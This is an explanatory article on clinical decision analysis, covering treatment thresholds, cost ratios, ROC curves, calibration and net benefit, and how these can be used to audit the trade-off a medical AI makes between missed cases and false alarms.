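# Treatment Thresholds and Decision Curves as Tools for Auditing How Medical AI Trades Missed Cases Against False Alarms

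## Missed cases, false alarms and how to compare their costs

Clinical decision analysis is the study of how to choose between medical actions when the diagnosis is uncertain. Two of its tools, the treatment threshold and the decision curve, concern a doctor's decision whether to operate, prescribe, refer or order a scan for someone who may have a disease. Acting on everyone harms healthy people, and acting on no one leaves sick people untreated. Any rule in between leads to some mistakes of both kinds, and preferring one rule over another implies a judgment about how many mistakes of one kind are as bad as one of the other.

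Many of these choices now involve software. Risk models turn a patient's measurements into a probability, imaging software marks suspicious scans, and people ask language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) whether they can wait to seek care. The mistakes can be serious. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health tool advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to written cases that needed emergency department care.

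### The two errors

Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a clinic and that 50 of them have a disease which needs treatment. An AI gives each patient a score, and the clinic treats everyone whose score reaches a certain cut-off. In this invented example the results are:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends treatment | 40 true positives | 95 false positives | 135 |
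| AI does not recommend it | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false negative, or missed case, is a patient who needed action and did not get it. A false positive, or false alarm, is a patient who got action and did not need it. Four percentages summarise the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom the AI recommends treatment: 40 of 50, or 80%.
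- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the AI leaves alone: 855 of 950, or 90%. The other 10% make up the false-positive rate.
- Positive predictive value is the share of the AI's recommendations that go to patients with the disease: 40 of 135, or about 30%.

Readers often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. Here the AI flags four in five sick patients (a sensitivity of 80%), yet seven in ten of the patients it flags are healthy (a positive predictive value of 30%). Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

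Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, describe a commercial program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity 95%. In a study where half the patients had a clot, a proportion common in submissions to regulators, about 5% of the program's alarms would be false. In a hospital where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of the same program's alarms would be false.

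### Moving the cut-off

The clinic can change the mix of errors without changing the AI. If the clinic lowers the cut-off, more patients qualify for treatment. Suppose the AI now finds 45 of the 50 sick patients, but false alarms rise from 95 to 190. The clinic has avoided five missed cases but added 95 false alarms, or 19 for each missed case avoided. If it raises the cut-off instead, false alarms might fall to 19 while missed cases rise to 20.

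The same trade-off appears in working models such as ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, tabulated its performance at several cut-offs. At a treatment cut-off of 10% risk, sensitivity was 97% and specificity 70%. At 50%, sensitivity fell to 76% and specificity rose to 90%, so a sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without its cut-off.

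A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each cut-off. The point for the cut-off in use is the model's operating point. Lowering the cut-off moves it up and to the right, towards fewer missed cases and more false alarms. If a model ranks patients well, its curve bulges towards the top left corner, where sensitivity is high and false alarms are few. Ranking no better than chance produces a straight diagonal. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the curve as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC is 0.5 for chance ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

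A clinic needs a model's probabilities to be calibrated as well as to rank patients correctly. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about 10% of them have the disease. A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that ranked patients about equally well, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the usual 20% cut-off, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while NICE Framingham would select 206 because it overestimated risk.

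### Why accuracy and AUC do not settle the matter

Accuracy, the share of patients whom the AI classifies correctly, is a poor way to choose among the clinic's three cut-offs. It is 96.1% at the high cut-off, 89.5% at the original one and 80.5% at the low one. An AI that never recommended treatment would miss every sick patient, yet its accuracy would be 95%, higher than at the original or low cut-off.

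Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equal errors. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximising accuracy amounts to minimising harm on the assumption that both errors are equally harmful. In prostate cancer screening, for example, a missed cancer may end in death, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Few patients would consider these harms equal. Yet accuracy remains the standard measure in much of machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at the two conferences that were not about health, and AUC was the most common at the health conference.

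AUC summarises the whole curve, but a clinic has to work at one point on it, and AUC does not show which point to choose. It also does not measure calibration. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The order of the patients and the AUC stay the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for calibrated models, AUC can be read as an average over many possible weightings of the two errors. However, the model's own scores determine how much each weighting counts in that average. Flores and colleagues object that those scores reflect how patients' features relate to disease, not how much harm a missed cancer does.

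AUC is still a reasonable measure of ranking. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject the criticism that it misleads when a disease is rare, because it was never designed to reflect the consequences of errors. For the same reason, they say that no AUC value is high enough to make a model "useful". They are much more critical of the F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that Klontzas and colleagues recommend over accuracy for rarer conditions. F1 ignores true negatives, and it was the only one of the 32 measures reviewed to fail both of the reviewers' main criteria. Neither AUC nor F1 lets a clinic enter its own weighting of missed cases and false alarms, so the dispute matters little for choosing a cut-off.

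### The cost ratio

The cost ratio is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive, so 10:1 means that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. "Cost" covers any harm, such as death, pain, anxiety or financial loss. The cost of a miss is how much worse off the patient is untreated than treated in time. In an ovarian cancer example, Wynants and colleagues put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if the model misses the cancer and 15% if it finds it, a difference of 80 percentage points. Unneeded surgery on a benign tumour carries a 5% risk of complications. Dividing 80 by 5 gives a cost ratio of 16:1.

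With a ratio in hand, the clinic can add up both errors in one unit, the harm of a single false alarm:

total harm = (cost ratio × false negatives) + false positives

| Cut-off | Missed cases | False alarms | Harm at 1:1 | Harm at 10:1 | Harm at 30:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 19 | 39 | 219 | 619 |
| Original | 10 | 95 | 105 | 195 | 395 |
| Low | 5 | 190 | 195 | 240 | 340 |

Each ratio gives a different cut-off, although the AI is the same in every row. More data about the AI would not show which column to use. The embolism software raises the same difficulty, since 63% of its alerts were false, or about 1.7 for every clot found. Klontzas and colleagues conclude from this that a hospital with few cases would be unwise to install it. A hospital that considers a missed clot ten times as bad as an unnecessary second look could well accept that rate, provided its radiologists would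 otherwise have overlooked those clots.

The table can also be used to work out the cost ratio that a cut-off implies. Of the three cut-offs, the original one does the least harm for any ratio between 7.6:1 and 19:1. A clinic that uses it therefore behaves as though a miss were worth somewhere between 8 and 19 false alarms, even if no one there has ever discussed the question. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes the general point that any method of choosing a cut-off gives a result that is optimal for some cost ratio. Smits criticises the Youden index, a popular method that picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This method treats a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm when 25% of the population has the disease, but only a third as bad when 75% has it. Doctors' values are unlikely to change in this way from one ward to the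 next.

Developers' defaults have the same effect. Imaging software typically comes with a cut-off of 0.5, according to Klontzas and colleagues, and buyers cannot always adjust it. If the scores are true probabilities, 0.5 is the right cut-off only for someone who thinks the two errors equally bad. (A urologist who takes a biopsy from a 10% risk of cancer upwards, by contrast, treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy.)

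A language model that gives advice in words has no visible cut-off, but it still sends some patients to hospital and tells others to wait. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that such a model necessarily trades off missed cases against false alarms, even when its instructions don't mention a trade-off. However, a model whose answers are erratic may follow no single ratio, in which case an outsider can report only the ratio that best fits its decisions.

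### What an audit has to find out

An audit of how a medical AI trades missed cases against false alarms must determine which cost ratio the people concerned endorse, which ratio the AI acts on, and how much harm the difference causes.

The endorsed ratio is the ratio, or range of ratios, that a named group accepts, either by answering a direct question or by adopting a policy. The group must be named because no ratio suits everyone. Yamin and colleagues mention a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and a parent worried about a child at midnight, who could all reasonably want different things from the same advice. The implied ratio is the one that best explains the decisions a person or an AI makes. A gap between the two ratios may cause a great deal of harm or hardly any. If the clinic endorses 10:1 and the AI runs at the high cut-off, the avoidable harm in the table is equivalent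 to 24 false alarms per 1,000 patients (219 minus 195). If the clinic endorses 30:1, the avoidable harm from the same AI at the same cut-off is equivalent to 279 false alarms per 1,000 patients.

An audit also has to identify whether an AI's fault is one of knowledge or of weighting. Suppose two AIs each miss 20 of the 50 sick patients. The first uses the high cut-off in the table and raises 19 false alarms. Lowering the cut-off would halve its misses but add 76 false alarms. This AI ranks patients well, but its cut-off is wrong for a clinic that cares strongly about misses. That is a fault of weighting, and a new cut-off or a clear instruction about priorities may be enough to correct it. The second AI already raises 190 false alarms and would have to raise 400 to reduce its misses to ten. It has a fault of knowledge because it ranks patients badly. No change of cut-off can fix that, so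 it needs better data or better training. An AI can also have both faults.

The same distinction exists for human doctors. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020), an economic study of how physicians judge suspected urinary tract infections, separates a doctor's skill, defined as the precision of the signal the doctor receives about the patient, from the payoffs the doctor attaches to each outcome. Two equally skilled doctors can therefore treat very different numbers of patients if they value the outcomes differently.

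Yamin and colleagues point out that tests recording only an AI's default behaviour cannot separate the two faults, because either can produce a low detection rate. The auditor also needs to know how the AI ranks patients, for instance from the probability it states for each one. However, an AI that ranks patients correctly but underestimates every risk will miss cases even if it applies exactly the ratio the clinic asked for. The auditor cannot distinguish it from an AI that gives too little weight to misses by looking at its recommendations alone. Moving the cut-off can help in both situations, but the auditor can tell them apart only by checking calibration.

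## How a treatment threshold follows from benefit and harm

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for the lowest probability of disease at which a treatment is worth giving. It applies when a doctor has no further tests to order and must decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi set out its assumptions in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*: the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the treatment has some downside for everyone who receives it but benefits only the sick.

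### Four outcomes and a point of indifference

Decision analysts give each of the four possible outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives) a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, uses influenza as its example. An antiviral drug costs $60 and shortens the illness by about a day, which the chapter values at $160. (Dollars keep the arithmetic simple, but any common unit would do, including years of healthy life.) If having flu at all is as bad as losing $500, a figure invented here, the four utilities are:

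| | Has flu | Does not have flu |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | −$400 | −$60 |
| Do not treat | −$500 | $0 |

The left-hand column gives the benefit of treating a sick patient, B, which is $100 after subtracting the price of the drug. The right-hand column gives the harm of treating a healthy one, H, which is $60. (Pauker and Kassirer called B the "net benefit" of treatment, a phrase that has a different meaning in decision curve analysis.)

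The doctor does not know which column the patient belongs in, only the probability of flu, p. The expected utility of an action is the average of its two possible utilities, weighted by how likely each is:

expected utility of treating = p × (−400) + (1 − p) × (−60)

expected utility of not treating = p × (−500) + (1 − p) × 0

At a 20% probability of flu, treating comes to −$128 and not treating to −$100, so the doctor should withhold the drug. At 50% the figures are −$230 and −$250, and the doctor should give it. Somewhere in between the two actions are equally good. Choosing to treat gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so the point of indifference is where

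p × B = (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p = H / (H + B)

For the flu drug this is 60 / 160, or 37.5%.

The invented $500 has no effect on the answer, because flu patients bear that loss with or without the drug. A very serious disease can therefore have a high treatment threshold if the available treatment does little for it. Severity lowers the threshold only to the extent that treatment can prevent the damage.

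### Converting thresholds to cost ratios

B is the cost of a false negative and H the cost of a false positive, so B / H is the cost ratio and the formula becomes:

threshold probability = 1 / (1 + cost ratio)

cost ratio = (1 − threshold probability) / threshold probability

| Threshold probability | Cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99:1 |
| 2% | 49:1 |
| 5% | 19:1 |
| 10% | 9:1 |
| 20% | 4:1 |
| 50% | 1:1 |
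| 80% | 1:4 |

A 10% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 9:1, as in the earlier example of the urologist, because of ten patients at that risk, one has the disease and nine do not. Reading it as 10:1 is an easy mistake that makes little difference at 10%, but at 50% the same mistake would turn a ratio of 1:1 into 2:1.

The same difference in threshold can reflect different gaps in values, depending on where the thresholds lie. Clinics with thresholds of 1% and 2% differ by a factor of two in how heavily they weigh a missed case against a false alarm, whereas clinics at 40% and 50% differ by a factor of only 1.5.

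### When a test is available

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended the method to cases where the doctor can also order a test, replacing the single threshold with two. Below the "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and act on the result.

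The flu example continues with a bedside test that has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. Positive results are 15 times as common in patients with flu as in patients without it (75% against 5%), so a positive result multiplies the odds of flu by 15. A negative result multiplies them by 0.26 (25% divided by 95%). The treatment threshold of 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.6. The two new thresholds are the starting points from which a test result would bring the odds exactly to 0.6:

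- For a positive result, the starting odds are 0.6 / 15 = 0.04, a probability of 4%.
- For a negative result, the starting odds are 0.6 / 0.26 = 2.3, a probability of 70%.

Suppose a patient has a 30% probability of flu. A positive test result raises it to 87% and a negative one lowers it to 10%, so the result determines whether the patient gets the drug. If the patient starts at 2%, a positive result raises the probability only to 23%, which is still too low to justify the drug, so testing would be pointless.

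So far the test has been free. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, adds its cost, T, which can include discomfort and risk. The expected cost of testing is then:

p × (1 − sensitivity) × B + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × H + T

The lower threshold is the probability at which the expected cost of testing equals the expected cost of not treating, p × B. The upper threshold is the probability at which it equals the expected cost of treating everyone, (1 − p) × H. If the flu test costs $10, the range of flu probabilities in which it is worth using shrinks from 4–70% to 17–57%. Even a perfect test at that price would be worth using only between 10% and 83%.

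Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, applied the method to patients with fever in rural Burkina Faso. They estimated that untreated malaria kills 0.14% of the adults who have it, and that treatment kills at most one patient in 10,000. Counting only deaths, they calculated a treatment threshold of 7.1% for adults. In the rainy season, testing was the best choice when the probability of malaria was between 3% and 60.9%. Since 25.1% of adults with fever had malaria that season, the nurse should test.

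Bisoffi and colleagues then added the price of the test and the drugs, valuing each death averted at €3,150. This raised the threshold for the standard treatment to 52.5%, and the test was no longer worth its price, so the nurse should neither test nor give that treatment. With a cheaper drug combination, the threshold was 10.3%, and the nurse should treat every adult with fever without testing. The probability of malaria was the same in all three calculations, but the recommendation changed because the researchers changed which costs they counted and which drug they assumed.

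### How the strength of a treatment sets the threshold

Many treatments are meant to prevent a future event. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that reduces the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% and causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. They assume that the two events are equally harmful. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk to 9%. The gain of one percentage point exactly offsets the 1% risk of the side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug instead cut the relative risk by 20%, a patient would break even at a 5% risk, which the drug would lower to 4%. In general, when the two harms are equally bad:

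threshold = risk of harm from the treatment / relative risk reduction

This is the 1975 formula in another form. Among patients who would have a heart attack without the drug, it prevents the attack in 10% and causes a side effect in 1%, so the benefit B is 9 percentage points. Among everyone else it only causes side effects, so the harm H is 1 point. The threshold, H / (H + B), is then 1 / 10, or 10%. For the stronger drug, B is 19 points, so the threshold is 1 / 20, or 5%.

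The cost ratio rose from 9:1 to 19:1, although nobody changed their mind about how bad a heart attack or a stroke is. A cost ratio therefore combines a value judgment with a fact about the treatment. A ratio that a hospital endorsed when only a weak drug existed will be out of date once a better drug arrives.

### Counting the same outcome twice

The formula can give absurd results if the analyst defines "disease" carelessly. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients who have already had one clot and may have another. In a trial, clots recurred in 42 of 594 patients on placebo (7.1%) and in 8 of 602 on the drug (1.3%), a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points.

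Suppose an analyst defines the disease as a new clot and also measures the benefit of treatment by the new clots it prevents among patients like those in the trial. The threshold is then 4.8% / (81.2% × 7.1%), or 83%, which is more certainty than any doctor waits for. It is too high because the analyst has counted the risk of recurrence twice, once in the probability that the doctor compares with the threshold and again in the size of the benefit.

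Djulbegovic and colleagues correct this by treating the patient's tendency to form clots as a diagnosis that is already certain and calculating a threshold for the risk of another clot. That threshold is 4.8% / 81.2%, or 5.9%, and the average patient's risk in the trial was slightly above it. The method is the same as for the heart drug above, so the objection applies only to how people use the formula. No correction is needed when the diagnosis and the outcome are separate, as with a cancer that a pathologist confirms and the deaths it later causes.

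The 5.9% threshold holds only if a bleed is as bad as a clot. According to research that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. The researchers argue that these thresholds fit clinical guidelines, which class a recurrence risk of 3% as low, 15% as intermediate and more than 30% as high. The guidelines are weak support for the thresholds, since they give the risk over five years and the trial lasted 6 to 12 months.

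### Treatments that fail, and attitudes to risk

In *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2017) object that the original model considers only the uncertainty of the diagnosis, although a treatment may also fail. Including that possibility raises the threshold, and they suggest that this may explain why doctors often require more certainty before treating than the model's threshold implies. If the flu drug worked in three quarters of patients, the average value of the time it saved would fall from $160 to $120, which would lower B from $100 to $60 and raise the threshold from 37.5% to 50%. If it worked in half of them, the threshold would be 75%.

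Djulbegovic and colleagues reply that, for someone who maximises expected utility, the result is the same however the analyst represents the effect of treatment. B can be an average over successes and failures. For instance, the weaker heart drug fails to help nine in ten of the patients who would have a heart attack without it, and its 10% threshold already accounts for this. Felder and Mayrhofer's point matters most when an analyst assumes that every sick patient gets the benefit of a successful treatment.

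Attitudes to risk can also move the threshold, as Sevim and Felder explain in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022). A risk-averse person will give up some average benefit for a narrower range of outcomes. When the diagnosis is uncertain, risk aversion favours treating, because treatment improves the worst outcome (being ill and untreated) and slightly worsens the best one. When the diagnosis is certain but the treatment may fail, treatment widens the range of outcomes, so risk aversion favours not treating. They also show mathematically that a dislike of not knowing the true probabilities has the same effect in each case.

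### Regret and intuition

The UCSF chapter describes B and H as amounts of regret, meaning the difference between what happened and the best that the doctor could have achieved with hindsight. In that sense regret is already part of the formula. Some researchers use the word for a feeling that the doctor anticipates, which may be out of proportion to the medical consequences. They ask how much the doctor would regret failing to treat a sick patient (regret of omission) and treating a healthy one (regret of commission), and put the answers into the same equation:

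regret-based threshold = 1 / (1 + regret of omission / regret of commission)

A doctor who dreads causing a bleed more than overlooking a clot will have a higher threshold than the medical evidence alone would justify.

Something other than benefit and harm seems to raise doctors' thresholds for treating tuberculosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports that calculations from benefits and harms give a threshold of about 2–3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. Regret explains at most part of this gap. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, adding regret and financial cost to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% they gave when asked directly. In a study of 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the same addition lowered the threshold from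 2.9% to 2.0%, while the stated threshold was 25%.

A more elaborate model draws on dual-process theories in psychology, which divide thinking into fast, intuitive processes and slow, analytical ones. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, give its threshold as:

T × [1 + γ / (2(1 − γ)) × (H₁ / H₂) × (1 − B₁ / H₁)]

T is the ordinary threshold and H₂ is the harm of treatment according to the evidence. B₁ and H₁ are the benefit and harm as the doctor feels them, measured through regret. γ is the weight of intuition and runs from 0 to 1. When γ is 0, the formula reduces to T. As γ rises, the threshold moves up if the felt harm is greater than the felt benefit and down if it is smaller.

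For example, suppose T is 25%, γ is 0.5 and the felt harm equals the actual harm. The threshold is 31% for a doctor who feels that the benefit is half as large as the harm, and 12.5% for one who feels that it is twice as large. The formula does not apply at γ = 1. There, the doctor compares felt benefit with felt harm and ignores the probability of disease, so no test result could change the decision.

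Both models were built to describe how doctors behave. A doctor's fear of blame may explain a high threshold, but it is no reason for the patient to accept a greater risk of untreated disease. There is a better case for counting the patient's own anticipated regret, because it is part of what the patient stands to lose.

### Whether doctors behave this way

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested the ordinary, regret-based and dual-process models in an online survey of 41 participants, all but two of them practising physicians. Each read three versions of a case of suspected pulmonary embolism and three of a case of acute myeloid leukaemia, in which the uncertain event was a relapse. The researchers varied the benefits and harms of treatment between versions. They also told participants, before the first version of each case, the probability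 above which treatment was justified. The thresholds below follow from the cost ratios that the researchers used:

| Case | Probability of disease or relapse | Cost ratio | Ordinary threshold | Would treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, base case | 50% | 3:1 | 25% | 40 of 41 |
| Embolism, high bleeding risk | 50% | 1:1 | 50% | 16 of 41 |
| Embolism, low bleeding risk | 50% | 10:1 | 9% | 41 of 41 |
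| Leukaemia, base case | 50% | 1:2 | 67% | 27 of 41 |
| Leukaemia, high relapse risk | 75% | 1:3 | 75% | 8 of 41 |
| Leukaemia, low relapse risk | 33% | 2:1 | 33% | 36 of 41 |

Fewer doctors chose to treat as the threshold rose. The embolism cases show this most clearly, because the probability of disease stayed at 50% and only the balance of benefit and harm changed. In the leukaemia cases, doctors were least willing to treat where a relapse was most likely, because treatment there did three times as much harm as good. These results support the idea that doctors want more certainty when a treatment is more harmful. They don't show that each doctor has a precise threshold, because anyone who considered harm at all would shift in the same direction.

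The researchers also compared each decision with the threshold that each model predicted, and the dual-process model matched the decisions best. The odds that a decision agreed with it were 2.61 times those for the ordinary model and 1.75 times those for the regret model. (The paper swaps these two figures, but its confidence intervals fit only the order given here.) The regret model was marginally better than the ordinary one, with an odds ratio of 1.49 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 2.23.

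This ranking is much less secure than the main result. In three of the six cases the probability equalled the ordinary threshold, so a doctor following the ordinary model would have had no reason to prefer either action, but the researchers counted only the decision to treat as agreement. The ordinary model's two worst scores, 39% and 20%, both came from such ties. The base leukaemia case appears to contain an error in the model's favour. The 50% risk was below the 67% threshold, so the model's recommendation was not to treat, yet the paper counts the 27 physicians who treated as agreeing with it. The comparison was also uneven, because the ordinary model used one threshold for everybody while the other two used each physician's own ratings of regret. Djulbegovic and colleagues call for larger studies, and only 16 of their participants had ever treated acute myeloid leukaemia.

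Other evidence suggests that doctors seldom reason with thresholds deliberately. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites studies showing that clinicians did not use the threshold method, that their stated thresholds differed from those at which they treated, and that physicians estimate individual patients' risks inaccurately. The paper concludes that thresholds are doubtful as a bedside procedure but potentially very useful for comparing physicians with one another or with a proposed standard.

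## Net benefit and how to read a decision curve

A doctor who knows a patient's probability of disease can use a treatment threshold to decide what to do, but the threshold doesn't settle whether a particular test or model is worth using. A full decision analysis can, but it often requires researchers to collect extra data, such as costs and patients' preferences. Most have instead reported measures of accuracy, which they can calculate from the patients they have already studied.

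In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a method that accounts for the consequences of a model's errors but needs only the data used to test it. They tried the method on models that predict whether prostate cancer has invaded the seminal vesicles, two glands next to the prostate.

Vickers and Elkin used the threshold probability in two ways. It classifies patients, since the doctor treats those whose risk is at or above it. It also determines how to weight the two errors, because a person's threshold implies how bad they consider a missed case relative to a false alarm. Both uses must share the same threshold to be consistent. If a man wants a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, his choice implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An analyst who weighted the errors 4:1 instead would be judging his decisions by values he does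 not hold.

### The formula

Suppose that a clinic treats every patient whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold p. Compared with treating no one, each true positive (TP) gains the benefit B and each false positive (FP) loses the harm H. The average gain among n patients is:

(TP / n) × B − (FP / n) × H

Dividing by B expresses the result in true positives. H / B is the inverse of the cost ratio, which equals the odds at the threshold, p / (1 − p). The formula becomes:

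net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p / (1 − p)

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares net benefit with the profit of a wine importer, who has to convert costs in euros into dollars before subtracting them from income. A net benefit of 0.03 is as good as finding three sick patients in every 100 without treating anyone healthy.

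Net benefit ranks strategies in the same order as total harm, because it equals the prevalence minus total harm divided by (cost ratio × n), where n is the number of patients. In the invented clinic described earlier, 5% of 1,000 patients were sick. At a cost ratio of 10:1, the clinic's original cut-off did harm equivalent to 195 false alarms, so its net benefit is 0.05 − 195 / (10 × 1,000), or 0.0305.

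Any model has to compete with two simple strategies. Treating no one produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is always 0. Treating everyone makes every sick patient a true positive and every healthy one a false positive:

net benefit of treating everyone = prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × p / (1 − p)

The net benefit of treating everyone equals the prevalence when the threshold is 0, because false positives then have no weight. It falls as the threshold rises, reaches 0 when the threshold equals the prevalence, and is negative at higher thresholds.

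A decision curve plots net benefit against threshold probability for the model and for both of these reference strategies. To draw it, the analyst chooses a threshold, counts the true and false positives among patients whose predicted risk is at or above it, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this for other thresholds. With a yes-or-no test, the counts stay the same at every threshold and only the weight on false positives changes.

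### Whom to biopsy

In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues use the example of men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood. Urologists routinely biopsy all of these men, but in the example only 10% have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. A further test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90% could select men for biopsy. Among 1,000 men, the test flags 40 of the 100 with high-grade cancer and 90 of the 900 without it.

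| Threshold | Cost ratio | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of biopsy for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49:1 | 0.038 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 19:1 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9:1 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 4:1 | 0.018 | −0.125 |

At a 10% threshold, the test has a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.090 / 9 = 0.030, while biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900 / 9 = 0. At a 5% threshold, the divisor is 19 instead of 9, and biopsying everyone has the higher net benefit. So on the same data, a urologist with a 10% threshold should use the test, while one with a 5% threshold should biopsy everyone.

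The guide also includes a statistical model that estimates each man's risk. The model has a higher net benefit than the test and both reference strategies at every threshold above 2% or 3%. Vickers and colleagues consider lower thresholds implausible for a procedure that is painful and can cause sepsis. The model is therefore the best choice for urologists with quite different preferences, who do not have to agree on a threshold before adopting it.

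In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) analysed data on 740 men who had a biopsy because of raised antigen levels, 192 of whom had cancer. A statistical model was better than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying no one at thresholds below about 90%. The researchers thought most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was the best strategy for nearly all of them.

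### Cancers found and biopsies avoided

Few people can intuitively interpret a net benefit of 0.030. Multiplying it by 1,000 shows that it is equivalent to finding 30 cancers per 1,000 men without doing any unnecessary biopsies.

Where the usual practice is to treat everyone, the number of interventions avoided is a more natural unit. Compared with biopsy for all, the test spares 810 healthy men a biopsy but misses 60 cancers. At 9:1, those 60 cancers are as bad as 540 unnecessary biopsies, which leaves a net gain of 270 biopsies avoided per 1,000 men. At 19:1 they are as bad as 1,140, and the test does as much harm as 330 additional unnecessary biopsies. The general formula is:

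interventions avoided per patient = (net benefit of the model − net benefit of treating everyone) × (1 − p) / p

By this measure, the statistical model in the guide avoids about 400 unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 men at a 10% threshold.

Researchers usually describe such a result as biopsies avoided without missing any cancers. Readers could take that literally, but the test misses 60 of every 100 high-grade cancers. The 270 avoided biopsies are the number left after subtracting a penalty for those missed cancers at the chosen exchange rate. Two strategies with the same net benefit can also have very different effects on a hospital. At a threshold of 6.9%, using the test and performing a biopsy on everyone have the same net benefit, but the test leads to 130 biopsies instead of 1,000.

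### What puts a curve above or below the reference lines

*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that the comparison with each reference strategy depends on one observed frequency. A model is better than treating no one if the frequency of disease among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the frequency among the patients it does not flag is below the threshold.

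In the biopsy example, 40 of the 130 flagged men have high-grade cancer (30.8%), and so do 60 of the 870 others (6.9%). The test is therefore better than both reference strategies at any threshold between 6.9% and 30.8%. The ranking reverses between 5% and 10% because an unflagged man's 6.9% risk is high enough to justify a biopsy at a 5% threshold but not at a 10% threshold.

A test with high sensitivity can still have a lower net benefit than biopsying everyone. In a 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues imagine 100 men, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. A blood marker is positive in 22 of the 25 and in 50 of the other 75. Its sensitivity is 88%, more than twice that of the test above. But three of the 28 men with a negative result (10.7%) have cancer. That is slightly above a threshold of 10%, so at that threshold biopsying everyone has the higher net benefit, 0.167 against 0.164.

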